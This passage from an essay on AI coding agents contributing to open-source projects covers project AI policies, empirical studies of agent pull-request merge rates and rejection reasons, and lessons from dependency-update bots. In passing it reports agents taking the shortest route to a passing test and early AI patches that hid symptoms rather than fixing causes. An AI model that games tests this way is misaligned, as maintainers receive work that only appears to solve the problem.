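A project can welcome agents and still not want a pull request for a particular issue. Some projects require contributors to have an accepted issue before they open a pull request. Yang and colleagues report that PyTorch, a machine-learning library, requires every pull request to have "an associated actionable Issue". CloudNativePG, which runs databases on clusters of machines, asks for a design discussion before any non-trivial change and warns that it may close pull requests that arrive "out of the blue". Docusaurus, a website generator, introduced a similar requirement for significant changes after receiving thousand-line AI-generated pull requests for features nobody had asked for.

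An issue may be open even though the maintainers haven't agreed to the change it requests. If the date library's maintainers are still debating whether to support a calendar format, a patch that adds it forces them to settle the question during review. The agent should read the whole discussion and look for a maintainer's decision, not enthusiastic comments from users. Some decisions also need the support of particular people. Zig, for example, accepts proposals to change the language only if a member of its core team agrees to file and champion them, whether or not AI was involved.

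Next, the agent should check whether somebody is already working on the issue by looking for an assignee, a linked pull request or a recent comment from a person who has started. GitHub allows competing pull requests, but a fast duplicate wastes the first contributor's work and makes the maintainers compare two solutions. If the assignee has gone quiet for months, the operator can ask whether they are still working on it.

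Finally, the project may have reserved the issue for learners. LLVM forbids using AI to fix issues labelled "good first issue", even if the contributor is experienced. In the December 2025 change that introduced the rule, *Forbid AI use for "good first issue" issues*, Baeder (2025) explains that these issues exist to help newcomers get to know the code, so "Using AI to fix them makes no sense." Robles and German found that six projects, including Firefox, protect such issues. The labels vary, and Hora and colleagues found two policy changes that barred AI from issues tagged "E-easy" and "E-has-instructions". An agent should leave such issues alone by default, even if it is searching for small, well-described tasks and they look ideal. This applies even in a project with no written rule, because the label shows that the maintainers want someone to learn from the work.

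Permission can also depend on who is running the agent. Robles and German found that 17 of their 209 projects, or 8%, explicitly distinguish between new and regular contributors. Five, including the terminal program Ghostty, let maintainers exempt people they trust from the AI rules. The Python type checker mypy closes pull requests that are mostly AI-generated, with little human input, when they come from new contributors. CPython, the main implementation of Python, has stricter rules for participants in mentorship programmes. PocketBase, a small database server, has temporarily limited pull requests to existing collaborators.

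### Why projects refuse code that works

Robles and German recorded the reasons for 42 bans on AI and 34 policies that allow it under conditions. They chose projects for variety, so their figures don't represent open source as a whole.

| Reason given | Bans (42) | Conditional policies (34) |
|---|---|---|
| Burden on maintainers | 34 | 30 |
| Code quality | 33 | 34 |
| Copyright and licensing | 24 | 9 |
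| Certifying the right to submit the code | 15 | not reported |
| Trust and dialogue between people | 15 | 14 |
| Learning and contributor development | 14 | 12 |
| Ethical objections to AI | 8 | not reported |
| Security | 3 | not reported |

Better code would resolve the objections about quality and security but only some of the others. Reviewing takes time even when the code is correct. Under LLVM's "golden rule", a change must be worth more than the time it takes to review, and a working patch can fail that test. If an agent rewrites forty files to fix a crash that almost nobody hits, reviewing the change may take more time than the fix is worth. LLVM calls such contributions "extractive", a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*.

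Someone also has to take responsibility for the code after it is submitted. CloudNativePG holds the human contributor solely responsible, and its policy rules out "The AI generated it" as an answer to a reviewer. Robles and German argue that when an agent chooses and submits a change by itself, the project has nobody to hold responsible. A reviewer can ask the agent to explain its patch and get a fluent reply, but there is no guarantee that the agent will still be available next year.

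Licensing is a separate problem, since a model may reproduce training code whose licence conflicts with the project's, and maintainers can't learn where code came from by testing it. The operating system NetBSD presumes that AI-generated code is "tainted" and requires written approval from its core team before anyone commits it. The emulator QEMU, in the policy that Yang and colleagues read in February 2026, refused all AI-generated contributions because the legal status of AI output was unsettled. It has since considered relaxing that ban, according to Feedbagel's *Zig project enforces strict anti-LLM contribution policy across all community interactions*. LLVM accepts the same legal risk but makes contributors responsible for it.

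How long a ban is likely to last depends partly on the reason for it. When Robles and German sorted the 42 bans by main reason, 18 were about quality and the work of maintaining poor code, 16 about copyright and 8 about ethics. Better models may lead some projects in the first group to lift their bans, and clearer law may do the same for some in the second. Neither would do much to change the minds of people who object to how AI companies obtain training data, treat workers or use energy. The developers of postmarketOS, a mobile operating system, give reasons of this kind.

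### Judging the code or the contributor

Some maintainers think it shouldn't matter how a contributor wrote the code. ClickHouse, a database, describes AI as "a normal developer's tool" and does not require contributors to mention it. Curl's quality and licensing obligations apply "independent if AI is used or not". Yang and colleagues put 13 of the 67 projects they studied in this quality-first group.

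There are good arguments for this position. The leap-day fix helps users no matter who wrote it. Maintainers often can't tell whether a contributor used AI, so a ban may mostly keep out honest people. A ban can also shut out people who need AI to take part, for instance because they struggle with English or lack some technical knowledge. Robles and German's principle of inclusive participation covers such people, and they also propose that projects judge AI use by its effects rather than by reflexive assumptions for or against it.

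The best reply is in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026), where Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation describes contributing as an iterated game in which most of a contributor's value comes in the later rounds. He compares it to poker, where "you play the person, not the cards", because maintainers put time into a newcomer's first pull request in the hope of gaining a trusted colleague.

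Robles and German similarly treat review as an investment under uncertainty. A simplified version of the calculation is:

expected return = (chance of merging × value of the change) + (chance the contributor stays × value of their later work) − cost of review

Suppose a patch takes two hours to review and has a 50% chance of being good enough to merge, which would save the maintainers three hours. The code saves them 1.5 hours on average, so reviewing it for the code alone loses half an hour. If the patch comes from a newcomer with a 5% chance of becoming a regular who saves the project 40 hours, their later work adds an average of two hours, and the review becomes worthwhile. The maintainers can therefore reasonably review the newcomer's patch and decline the other, even if the code is identical.

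Some people object to Zig's AI ban on the grounds that nobody can reliably detect AI. *Note on Contributor Poker and Zig’s AI Ban via kristoff.it* (Beckman, 2026) quotes Cro's response that they "have completely missed the point". Zig's aim is to choose whom to invest in, and Cro considers it irrational to bet on users of language models while there is "a huge pool of other contributors" without that risk.

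The argument depends heavily on that pool, and many small projects don't have one. It also depends on how many newcomers stay. If the chance of staying is 1% instead of 5%, the newcomer's later work is worth only 0.4 hours in the example, and the review is no longer worthwhile. Many contributors leave after a change or two, so the lower figure may often be more realistic. A newcomer who uses AI may still stay. Rahman and colleagues point out that a newcomer may rely on it heavily and still understand, check and take responsibility for the change.

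Judging contributors also harms honest strangers. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, which estimated that the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than it would otherwise have been. The drop may reflect worse submissions, more defensive maintainers, or both.

When an autonomous agent has nobody behind it who might join the project, the second term in the calculation is zero and only the code can justify the review. The quality-first position is then strongest when the code is quick to check. If the review in the example took one hour instead of two, the agent's patch would be worth reviewing. LLVM's policy cites a real pull request that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimisation preserves a program's behaviour. LLVM treats the proof as a strong sign of both value and correctness. The database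 project DuckDB similarly treats bug fixes as easier to verify than new features, which need design judgement.

Even projects that put quality first usually want more than good code. The maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a collection of settings for the command line, have no interest in "policing tooling" but insist on accountability. Maintainers get to decide for their own project, so an operator who thinks a ban is foolish can try to persuade them, but shouldn't have an agent submit the code anyway.

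### When there is no clear permission

Most projects have no AI policy for the agent to find. Hora and colleagues found one in 245 of the 2,000 popular repositories they sampled, or about 12%. Robles and German caution that nobody knows whether projects without a policy are content, are handling problems informally or haven't yet noticed any problems.

If a project has no policy on machine-generated contributions, its ordinary contribution rules still apply. A person directing an agent can follow them by reading the change, testing it and submitting it under their own name. An agent working alone should not open the pull request. It can prepare the patch in its operator's copy of the repository, list the rules it checked and let the operator decide whether to submit it.

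One reason for this default is that only three of the 281 policies accept full automation, while 189 require a high level of human involvement. Projects without a policy might be more permissive, but the data contain no evidence that most of them want unsupervised agents. Projects that do want AI contributions can easily say so, as the text-editor toolkit Plate does with "AI/Vibe-Coded PRs Welcome!"

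Wrongly submitting a patch also does more harm than wrongly withholding one. A withheld fix may reach the project late or never, but the operator still has a working copy, whereas volunteers can't recover the time they spend on an unwanted submission. Because the agent applies the same default in every repository it visits, a small misjudgement about one project can lead to thousands of unwanted pull requests. Holding back by default does mean that some neglected projects will miss fixes they would have welcomed, which is a reason to make it easy for operators to approve a patch.

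The operator, rather than the agent, should ask for permission, once and in their own words, after checking that nobody has already answered the question. An automated question takes a maintainer's attention too, and 78 policies forbid AI-written communication.

When two rules conflict, the agent should follow the stricter one until a maintainer clarifies. For example, if CONTRIBUTING.md allows AI-assisted code but AGENTS.md forbids automated submission, the agent can help write the patch, but a person has to submit it. The agent also shouldn't treat text in a repository as permission to do more than its operator has authorised. It can safely obey an instruction to stay away, but llama.cpp's maintainers also ask autonomous agents to change their memory or configuration to exclude the project, and the operator should decide how to store that exclusion. A dated record is best, so that the agent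 stays away by default and the operator can check later whether the rule has changed.

Operators who want an agent to contribute without approval for each change can ask the project for an exception. LLVM has granted one to a bot that uses language models to help maintain the files for the Bazel build system. The bot's proposers described its task publicly, and the project's council approved it. LLVM will judge any future request by whether the bot would be useful to the project or would create work for its maintainers.

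## Choosing a change the project wants

A project can allow AI-assisted work and have an unclaimed open issue, and still have no use for an agent's patch. Merge rates vary with the kind of task and, more weakly, with the size of the change. Reviewers who explain why they rejected an agent's work often say that another pull request has already solved the problem.

### Merge rates by type of task

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) compared types of task across the 33,596 agent-authored pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories. Projects had merged 71.5% of them. They merged documentation, CI and build changes more often than features and bug fixes, and performance work least often. In the table below, the rates for individual agents come from Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, and the overall rates for tests and features are calculated from those. All the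 rates count open pull requests as unmerged.

| Task | Pull requests | All agents | Codex | Copilot | Devin | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 3,887 | 84% | 92% | 61% | 71% | 74% |
| CI | 411 | 79% | 86% | 63% | 61% | 94% |
| Tests | 2,356 | 79% | 84% | 37% | 50% | 62% |
| Build | 627 | 74% | 87% | 50% | 58% | 57% |
| Features | 14,450 | 71% | 81% | 38% | 54% | 60% |
| Bug fixes | 8,106 | 65% | 82% | 42% | 43% | 68% |
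| Performance | 340 | 55% | 68% | 27% | 35% | 46% |

The table leaves out Claude Code, which had fewer than ten pull requests in four of the seven categories.

Documentation had a higher merge rate than features or bug fixes for every agent, so its lead doesn't depend on which agent wrote the most of it. The overall rates for some other types of change are less reliable. Test changes have a high overall merge rate only because Codex, which had high rates for nearly everything, wrote 2,029 of the 2,356. Test changes had a lower merge rate than bug fixes for Copilot, as did build changes for Cursor.

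A maintainer can quickly check a corrected sentence in a manual, but reviewing a performance fix means measuring whether the code is faster and deciding whether the gain justifies code that is harder to read. *Merged, Not Measured* found that projects were more likely to merge performance fixes that removed code than ones that added new mechanisms. The tests and measurements attached to a fix had no detectable effect on whether it was merged. The best predictor of merging was how the project had treated earlier agent pull requests. An operator may therefore predict acceptance better from a project's recent response to such pull requests than from the type of task.

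These rates don't give outsiders a reason to look for documentation to edit, because most of the merged pull requests came from people who could merge their own work and had presumably picked tasks they wanted done. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, the odds of a merge were about 5,419 times higher for agent pull requests when the submitter also made the decision. That ratio partly reflects how rarely people reject their own work, but it is far larger than any difference between documentation and bug fixes. An outsider's CI change may do worse than the table suggests, because CI scripts often have access to a project's passwords and keys.

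### Size

Larger changes are less likely to be merged. Farrag cites *The Dose Makes the Agent* (Destefanis et al., 2026), which found this pattern for every agent. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found the same after controlling for which agent wrote the change and how much reviewers engaged with it.

The difference is modest, though. If you pick one merged and one unmerged pull request at random from the data Ehsani and colleagues used, the unmerged one will have more changed lines a little under 60% of the time. They write that each additional line lowers the odds of a merge by about 1%, but the coefficient they report implies a drop of only about 0.3% per thousand lines. Failed CI checks mattered more, with each one lowering the odds by about 15%.

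Other measures of size give weaker results. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* found no significant association between merging and the number of files or directories changed. Each extra commit went with about 5% lower odds of merging, but a pull request also gains commits when a reviewer keeps asking for corrections, so a high count may result from trouble in review rather than cause it.

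None of these studies tested whether the same work does better when split into smaller pull requests, but reviewers do ask for this. One maintainer quoted by Ehsani and colleagues wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". In the sample that Nakashima and colleagues read, reviewers or authors gave excessive size as the reason for 1.5% of the rejected agent pull requests and none of the human ones.

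An agent should solve one problem per pull request and include only the changes needed to solve it. If it fixes a leap-day crash, it shouldn't also reformat the file and rename three functions. But splitting a rewrite nobody asked for into forty small pull requests doesn't make the maintainers want it, and they then have to close forty pull requests instead of one.

### Why projects close agent pull requests

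Ehsani and colleagues also read 600 rejected pull requests from the five agents and recorded the main reason each was rejected. Two researchers labelled the first 50 separately and agreed only moderately, so they revised the categories and reached strong agreement on the first 100. They divided the remaining 500 between them, so only one person read each of those.

| Level | Pull requests | Share | Reasons |
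|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 228 | 38% | Closed with no meaningful human response |
| Pull request | 188 | 31% | 142 duplicates, 24 unwanted features, 13 with no functional change, 7 with a wrong task description, 2 on the wrong branch |
| Code | 133 | 22% | 99 failed CI or tests, 19 incorrect, 15 incomplete |
| Agent behaviour | 13 | 2% | 9 failures to follow reviewers' instructions, 4 licensing problems |
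| Unknown | 38 | 6% | No longer accessible |

Excluding the pull requests that nobody responded to or that had disappeared, 43% of the remaining 334 were duplicates and 30% failed CI or tests. Only 10% had wrong or incomplete code that a reviewer had to point out.

The categories are less distinct than they appear in the table. Ehsani and colleagues' examples of unwanted features include the request for smaller pull requests and a comment that newer changes had superseded the work. Some of the 24 unwanted features may therefore have been changes the project wanted in another form.

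*Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) covers only bug fixes. Projects had merged 65.0% of the 8,106 fixes, closed 26.1% without merging and left 8.9% open. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) covers only security changes, and projects had merged 52.4% of the 675. The next table groups the reasons that each study found. For Nakashima and colleagues, it includes only the agents' pull requests.

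| Study | Rejected pull requests read | No review, no reason or inactivity | Replaced by another change | Failed tests, build or deployment | Wrong, incomplete or breaking code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues (all tasks) | 600 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 6% |
| Nakashima and colleagues (all tasks) | 545 | 77% | 9% | no category | 1% |
| Alam and colleagues (bug fixes) | 326 | 18% | 22% | 23% | 15% |
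| Rabbi and colleagues (security) | 219 | 51% | 5% | 4% | 11% |

In the first three studies, the most common single reason researchers could identify, apart from inactivity, was that another change had replaced the pull request. For security work, bugs and broken interfaces were more common reasons than duplicates. All four studies used the same subset of popular repositories from AIDev, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across four separate datasets would be.

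People also submit duplicates. Nakashima and colleagues found that another solution had replaced 15.6% of rejected human pull requests, compared with 9.2% of rejected agent pull requests. Some duplicates are harmless, as when a team combines several of its own pull requests into one.

Others could have been avoided with a better search. Alam and colleagues describe a pull request that fixed one error in handling JSON data. The project closed it after merging a broader pull request that improved support for a family of JSON types. A search for only the name of the error could easily have missed the broader one. An agent should therefore search open and recently merged pull requests by the files and functions they change, as well as by issue number. It should search again just before submitting, because somebody may have fixed the bug in the meantime.

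Failed tests are easier to prevent. Codex accounted for 50 of the 59 test failures that Alam and colleagues found, even though it had the highest merge rate for fixes. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes another 23 rejections to the agent's provider, for example because Copilot had reached a usage limit. That group includes pull requests with no commits. An agent would avoid most of these problems if it opened a pull request only after finishing the change and running the project's checks.

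Rabbi and colleagues also ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for known weaknesses, on each security change. It raised new alerts on 14% of the merged pull requests and 13% of the rejected ones. Many alerts are false alarms, but reviewers showed no sign of filtering out the changes that triggered them.

### What silence leaves unknown

The share of unexplained rejections in the table above ranges from 18% to 77%. The range is wide partly because Nakashima and colleagues relied on the review discussion, while Alam and colleagues also checked linked issues to see whether another merged pull request had fixed the bug.

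Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests, excluding any without a human comment. They attributed 35.7% of the rejections to a clear failure by the agent and 31.2% to causes such as duplication or inactivity, and found no observable reason for the other 33.1%. They conclude that agent failures do not account for most rejections. That holds for the failures they could identify, but the agents' share is 53% among rejections with a known reason, and would be 68.8% of all rejections if every unexplained case were also an agent failure.

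It is just as hard to say how often agents build things nobody wants, because many pull requests get no human response. Ehsani and colleagues found 24 unwanted features, or 4% of their sample. If every pull request without a human response was also unwanted, the figure would be 42%. The true figure is probably in between, because ignoring an unwanted change takes less effort than explaining why it is unwanted.

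Hostility to AI may be hidden in the same way, since a maintainer who dislikes AI code can close a pull request without saying why. Nakashima and colleagues found one rejected agent pull request whose reviewer cited a lack of confidence in AI-generated code, and Rabbi and colleagues found such distrust in 1.8% of security rejections.

Developers who train or tune an agent on merge outcomes should treat pull requests closed without explanation as missing data. Otherwise the agent may learn to rewrite code that nobody read, when the problem was that the project had no use for the change.

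### Correct code for the wrong problem

Passing CI doesn't show that the project wants a change. When an agent writes both the code and the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding.

Suppose the date library crashes when a user enters 29 February 2025, a date that doesn't exist. An agent changes the library to return 1 March instead and adds a test for that result. The crash is gone and CI passes. But the maintainers wanted a clear error message. If they merged the patch, a booking system that uses the library could silently move a customer's appointment, which is worse than refusing the date.

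An agent can also solve a problem that nobody has. If it looks for flaws in the library, it may find that dates before the year 1 give odd results. It can fix that with well-tested code, but if no user has such dates, the project gets a hundred more lines to maintain and no benefit. A maintainer quoted by Ehsani and colleagues said of an agent's pull request that "it doesn't look like it belongs in our repo".

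Alam and colleagues found that 8.0% of the rejected fixes were for issues that had become obsolete or low in priority, including one that later code changes had already resolved. An agent can catch obsolete issues by reproducing the bug on the newest version of the code before starting a fix. Reproducing the bug won't show whether it matters to the maintainers, so the agent also needs some sign from them that it does.

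A change can also address the right problem but ignore the rest of the project. In Arize's Phoenix project, an agent documented one function for evaluating data, and a reviewer replied that another existing function was the more common choice for batch work. Farrag found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests named something that already existed elsewhere in the repository. Such comments were more common in larger repositories, on both human and agent pull requests. Before adding a function, an agent should check whether the project already has one that does the job and how it has solved similar problems.

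### When maintainers have agents of their own

Even a correct patch for a real problem may save maintainers little time if they can generate one themselves. Suppose a maintainer needs five minutes to hand an issue to the project's own agent and twenty to review the result. An outsider's generated patch saves the first five minutes, but suppose its review takes thirty because the maintainer doesn't know what the outsider's agent was told or what it tends to get wrong. Accepting the patch then takes five minutes longer than using the project's own agent.

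Some projects have acted on this reasoning. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that the agent framework Flue and the drawing tool tldraw refuse outside pull requests, partly because most are AI-generated, and that their maintainers prefer to use their own agents. Flue automatically closes each outside pull request and turns it into an issue if it reports or fixes a bug, or a discussion if it proposes a feature. This way, the project keeps the information about what users need and discards the code.

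Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests by late June 2026. Vercel then set up a group of agents, including separate ones to reproduce bugs, fix them and review the fixes. Vercel engineer Lars Grammel explained that after an agent has fixed many bugs of one kind, "we develop trust in that particular agent configuration". He recommended that other open source projects consider using their own agents, because reviewing the results can take less time.

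By Vercel's own figures, four weeks after it introduced the system, the system was writing 25–35% of the pull requests merged into the AI SDK and closing 70–80% of issues, though closing an issue doesn't always mean solving it. At least 65% of merged pull requests still came from elsewhere, but MacManus doesn't say how many of those were from outsiders. The project's agents have added to outside contributions without entirely replacing them.

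The argument is strongest for projects like these, which have money for models and staff who know how to run agents. A volunteer with neither may welcome a finished patch. The argument is also weaker when the patch was hard to produce, for instance because the outsider's agent searched for days or tested the change on hardware the maintainers don't own.

### Useful patches at SwiftTerm

Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminal programs. He uses AI heavily but still wants outside pull requests. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026), he estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. The early AI-written patches he found in other people's copies of the project hid symptoms without fixing their causes. He writes that over the past year, AI fixes have moved to "pretty much landing in the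 right ballpark".

The first version of a patch often still needs work, because many agents take the shortest route to a passing test without considering the rest of the library. Before he reads a patch line by line, de Icaza runs review agents from two companies, which he pays for himself. These agents find design flaws and side effects that would take him hours to trace. He passes the findings to the contributor or, if the contributor has disappeared and the bug is critical, finishes the patch himself.

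The library's maintainer could have his own agents write the fixes, but he values contributions as evidence because "every PR represents a real pain point caught in the wild." Someone hit a problem while using the library and cared enough to send a solution, which he considers a better guide to what needs fixing than his own wish list.

This holds only if the sender uses the software. De Icaza once found a copy of SwiftTerm in which someone had apparently set an agent to fix all the open issues in rapid succession. The patches weren't worth merging, and if that person had submitted them, he would have learned nothing from them about which bugs were hurting users. His account also covers only one library and rests on his own estimate. Discussing the game engine Godot, he acknowledges that a project with far more contributors may not be able to give each patch this much attention.

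Flue's maintainers and de Icaza disagree about what to do with the code in a pull request, but both treat the pull request as a report of what somebody needs.

### What an outsider can still add

The maintainers' agent can read the whole repository, but it can't see what happens when other people use the software. An outsider who hit the leap-day crash can explain that it stops a clinic from printing its appointment list, and can say how often it happens and whether there is a workaround. This helps the maintainers decide whether the bug matters and what a good fix would do. The operator should supply this account, because an agent without the facts can only make up a plausible one.

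A reproduction is also valuable no matter who writes the fix. It includes the smallest input that triggers the problem, the version of the software, and the result the user expected. An agent can do much of this work well, such as cutting a large failing file down to a few lines and checking that the bug still occurs in the latest code.

Outsiders also have environments that the maintainers lack, such as an old phone, an unusual operating system or a database with ten years of real records. They can test a fix there even if they didn't write it. According to MacManus, the web framework Astro already has agents that reproduce a reported bug and suggest a fix, then get the user to verify the fix before any maintainer looks at the issue.

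An operator who can offer one of these things should choose a form of contribution that suits the project. A patch gives maintainers a starting point if they welcome outside code. If they run their own agents or close outside pull requests, the operator should send the use case and the reproduction as an issue, and offer to test the resulting change. The operator should instead report security problems through the project's private channel.

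If the operator can offer only the patch, the agent should usually leave the task alone unless a maintainer has asked for help with it. This will often be the case when an agent finds its work by scanning issue trackers. Operators can avoid this by starting from problems they have met in software they use.

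## How often to submit: lessons from dependency-update bots

Maintainers can want every change that an automated contributor sends and still turn the contributor off because it sends too many. Dependency-update bots are the longest-running example of an automated contributor, and researchers have studied thousands of projects that kept, adjusted or removed them.

Most projects keep a file that lists the outside libraries they use and the version of each. When a library's author publishes a new version, a dependency-update bot changes the version number in that file and opens a pull request, and CI tests the project with the new version. The maintainer doesn't have to look for updates and can merge the pull request with a click. Greenkeeper's *Documentation* says the purpose is to make sure developers know when an update breaks their code.

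### Why a correct update can break a project

A bot's pull request can be correct and still break a project whose code depends on something that the new version changed. Mirhosseini and Parnin (2017), in *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?*, give the example of a MongoDB library. Version 2.0 accepted a sort order written as a list of objects, but version 2.1 required a list of lists. A program that still used the old form would no longer work correctly after the update, even though the pull request had changed only a version number.

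Authors commonly raise the first part of a version number to warn of incompatible changes and the later parts for new features and fixes, so going from 2.0 to 2.1 should have been safe. CI catches incompatible changes only if the tests cover the affected feature. One developer in the same study settled for an earlier release of an email library after finding that a new version had moved its built-in settings for Gmail and other providers into separate plugins.

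*When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?* (2026) lists the work that an update can create for maintainers, who may have to adapt their code to a changed interface, rewrite tests, reconfigure their tools, or hold other libraries at older versions. This work can take an afternoon even when the pull request changes only one line.

### Greenkeeper and update suspicion

Mirhosseini and Parnin compared 7,470 JavaScript projects. Greenkeeper had sent pull requests to 2,578 of them, 3,619 displayed a badge that turned red when dependencies were out of date, and 1,273 used neither. The Greenkeeper projects upgraded 1.6 times as often as projects with neither, and the badge projects 1.4 times as often. Projects that care about updates are probably more likely to install either tool, so some of the difference would have existed anyway. The Greenkeeper projects upgraded only about 14% more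 often than the badge projects, even though the badge doesn't interrupt maintainers.

Projects merged about a third of Greenkeeper's pull requests. Nearly a quarter of the builds failed, and developers made roughly one downgrade for every six upgrades, typically within two or three days of upgrading. Some developers whose code had broken after an update became suspicious of later updates, even harmless ones, and one asked, "If everything is working now, why would I touch it?"

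Frequent updates make such an experience more likely. If each update independently has a 24% chance of failing, a maintainer who receives ten has a 94% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Frequent updates also tire people out. JavaScript authors sometimes publish several versions within minutes, for example to remove a forgotten debugging line, and Greenkeeper could send each project a pull request for every version. Several users wanted these combined. The 62 developers surveyed worried most about breaking changes, understanding what a change would affect, and the effort of adapting to it. They worried least about checking whether new versions existed, which was what Greenkeeper did best.

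### Why bots wait longer than people

*Bots Don't Mind Waiting, Do They?* (Wyrich, Ghit and colleagues, 2021) examined 20.6 million GitHub pull requests from 2019 and 2020, about a third of which were opened by bots. Projects merged 37% of the bots' pull requests and 73% of the humans'. People took 13 minutes on average to respond to a human's pull request and 12.3 hours to respond to a bot's, although the bots' changes were smaller.

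These figures probably exaggerate any prejudice against bots. Most of the bots' pull requests updated dependencies, which is rarely urgent. Dependabot also closes its own pull requests once they are out of date, and the study counts those as unmerged. Many of the people probably merged their own work, since humans' pull requests took only 14 minutes to merge on average.

Pull requests from bots may also wait because nobody feels responsible for them. In *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot*, Wyrich, Hebig and colleagues (2020) had a bot send small code clean-ups to a team of 11 software students for 41 days. At first it opened one pull request a day. After interviewing two of the students, the researchers limited it to opening pull requests on the team's two meeting days, with at most four open at a time.

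The students liked the bot. They merged ten of its 14 pull requests and rejected none, but they handled fewer after the limit on open pull requests took effect. Four were still open at the end, which blocked the bot from sending more, and the team had deliberately left two of those open as reminders of a defect. Most of the students decided in hindsight that the limit hadn't helped. A limit stops neglected pull requests from piling up, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to read them. The students' most common request was to make someone on the team responsible for reviewing the bot's work.

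The 2021 study raises the possibility that bots should be more intrusive, so that people deal with their work. *Don't Disturb Me* (Wessel, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) gives good reasons to doubt this, because a pushier bot would draw attention away from other things in the project. The most common complaint about bots among the 21 practitioners interviewed was noise. Interviewees said they missed important comments from people among the automated ones, and one described wasting five minutes working out that a message was spam.

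Eight interviewees complained about how often or when bots acted, five about long messages and four about actions nobody had wanted. Eight said that having several bots on one project made the noise worse. Faults can also cause bursts of activity, such as when a bot that closes inactive issues recovers from a failure and posts all the comments it missed at once.

Changes that are correct and easy to review can also be unwelcome. A bot called Orthographic Pedant searched GitHub for spelling mistakes and opened pull requests to fix them in projects that had not asked for this. One interviewee explained the objection: "people want to have agency, they want to have a choice."

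### Dependabot in 1,823 projects

GitHub built Dependabot into its platform in 2020. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,823 active projects that used Dependabot and over 500,000 of its pull requests, and surveyed 131 developers. Half of the projects had received more than 200 pull requests from Dependabot.

Projects merged 70% of the ordinary updates, half of them within about four hours. They merged slightly more of the security updates, about 75%, but took longer on average. Many pull requests went unmerged without a maintainer rejecting them. He et al. inspected ten closed ones and found that Dependabot had closed nine itself, because a newer version or a manual upgrade had made them obsolete.

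Dependabot did seem to keep projects up to date. In 613 JavaScript projects, dependencies were on average 74 days behind the latest release three months before the project adopted Dependabot, 49 days behind at adoption, and 25 days behind three months later. Maintainers had therefore started paying attention to their dependencies before adoption, but a regression that allows for this earlier trend still shows a drop of about 31 days at adoption.

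Maintainers tended to start with frequent updates and cut back later. More than half of the configurations had Dependabot check for updates daily, and 36% allowed more open pull requests than the default limit of five. But 336 projects lengthened the interval between checks. Of the changes to the limit made more than 90 days after adoption, 62.5% lowered it, and one developer set it to a single pull request. About half of the survey respondents had adjusted Dependabot to make it less noisy, while 31% agreed that it often opened more pull requests than they could handle. That share might have been higher if respondents had left the settings alone.

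Dependabot displays a compatibility score, which is meant to reduce update suspicion. The score is the share of CI runs that passed when projects made the same update. Only 3.4% of the pull requests had one. A score requires many projects to move between the same two versions, and fewer than 1,000 of about 167,000 version pairs had more than 50 test results. Where scores existed, projects merged 80% of the updates with a perfect score and 30% of those scoring below 80%. Maintainers may have relied on the scores, but the difference could also arise because an update that fails in other projects is likely to fail the maintainer's own tests.

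Test failures can also be misleading. *There's no Such Thing as a Free Lunch* (Rombaut, Cogo and colleagues, 2023, cited in He et al.) found that many of Greenkeeper's warnings about broken updates were false alarms caused by problems in the projects' own CI. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptography software for the Go language, argues that false alarms also make projects less secure, because people who get a constant stream of low-value alerts respond to all of them with a routine update, even though a real vulnerability may require them to replace passwords or warn users.

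### Why projects dropped Dependabot

Of the 1,823 projects, 206 (11.3%) had stopped using Dependabot for version updates. Only 27 had recorded why, and some gave more than one reason.

| Reason for dropping Dependabot | Projects (of 27) |
|---|---|
| Notification fatigue | 9 |
| No way to group updates | 7 |
| Problems with the project's package manager | 7 |
| Too few settings | 5 |
| No automatic merging | 3 |
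| Heavy use of CI | 3 |
| Bugs in Dependabot | 2 |
| Poor support for branches | 1 |
| Could not change custom files | 1 |

The 206 projects didn't all decide independently. Octokit, a single organisation, owned 26 of them and dropped the bot from all 26 in the same month. Most of the projects still wanted automation. At least 141 switched to another bot or an automated process of their own, and 122 of these chose Renovate, which could group updates. *Dependency management bots in open-source systems* found that 77% of projects experimented with more than one bot before adopting one or switching.

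He and colleagues studied only projects that had merged at least ten Dependabot pull requests, which favours satisfied users. A project that received 200, merged nine and removed the bot would be excluded. Among all projects that tried Dependabot, the merge rate was therefore probably below 70%, and the share that dropped it was probably above 11.3%. The rise from Greenkeeper's one-third to Dependabot's 70% also doesn't show that bots improved, because Mirhosseini and Parnin's Greenkeeper sample included projects that had received just one pull request, whether or not they merged it.

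Merge rates also leave out updates that maintainers make by hand after a pull request reminds them. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined 1,677 cases in which Java projects adopted a security fix, and 41.7% had no linked pull request or issue. A bot may be useful to maintainers who rarely merge its pull requests, though they could get the same benefit from a weekly list of available updates.

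### A reviewer's week

Suppose a maintainer has five hours a week for reviews and each pull request takes 20 minutes, so they can review 15 a week. If a bot opens 40 pull requests a week, one per update, 25 go unreviewed. After four weeks, 100 are waiting, unless newer versions have replaced some of them. The maintainer has had no time to review pull requests from people.

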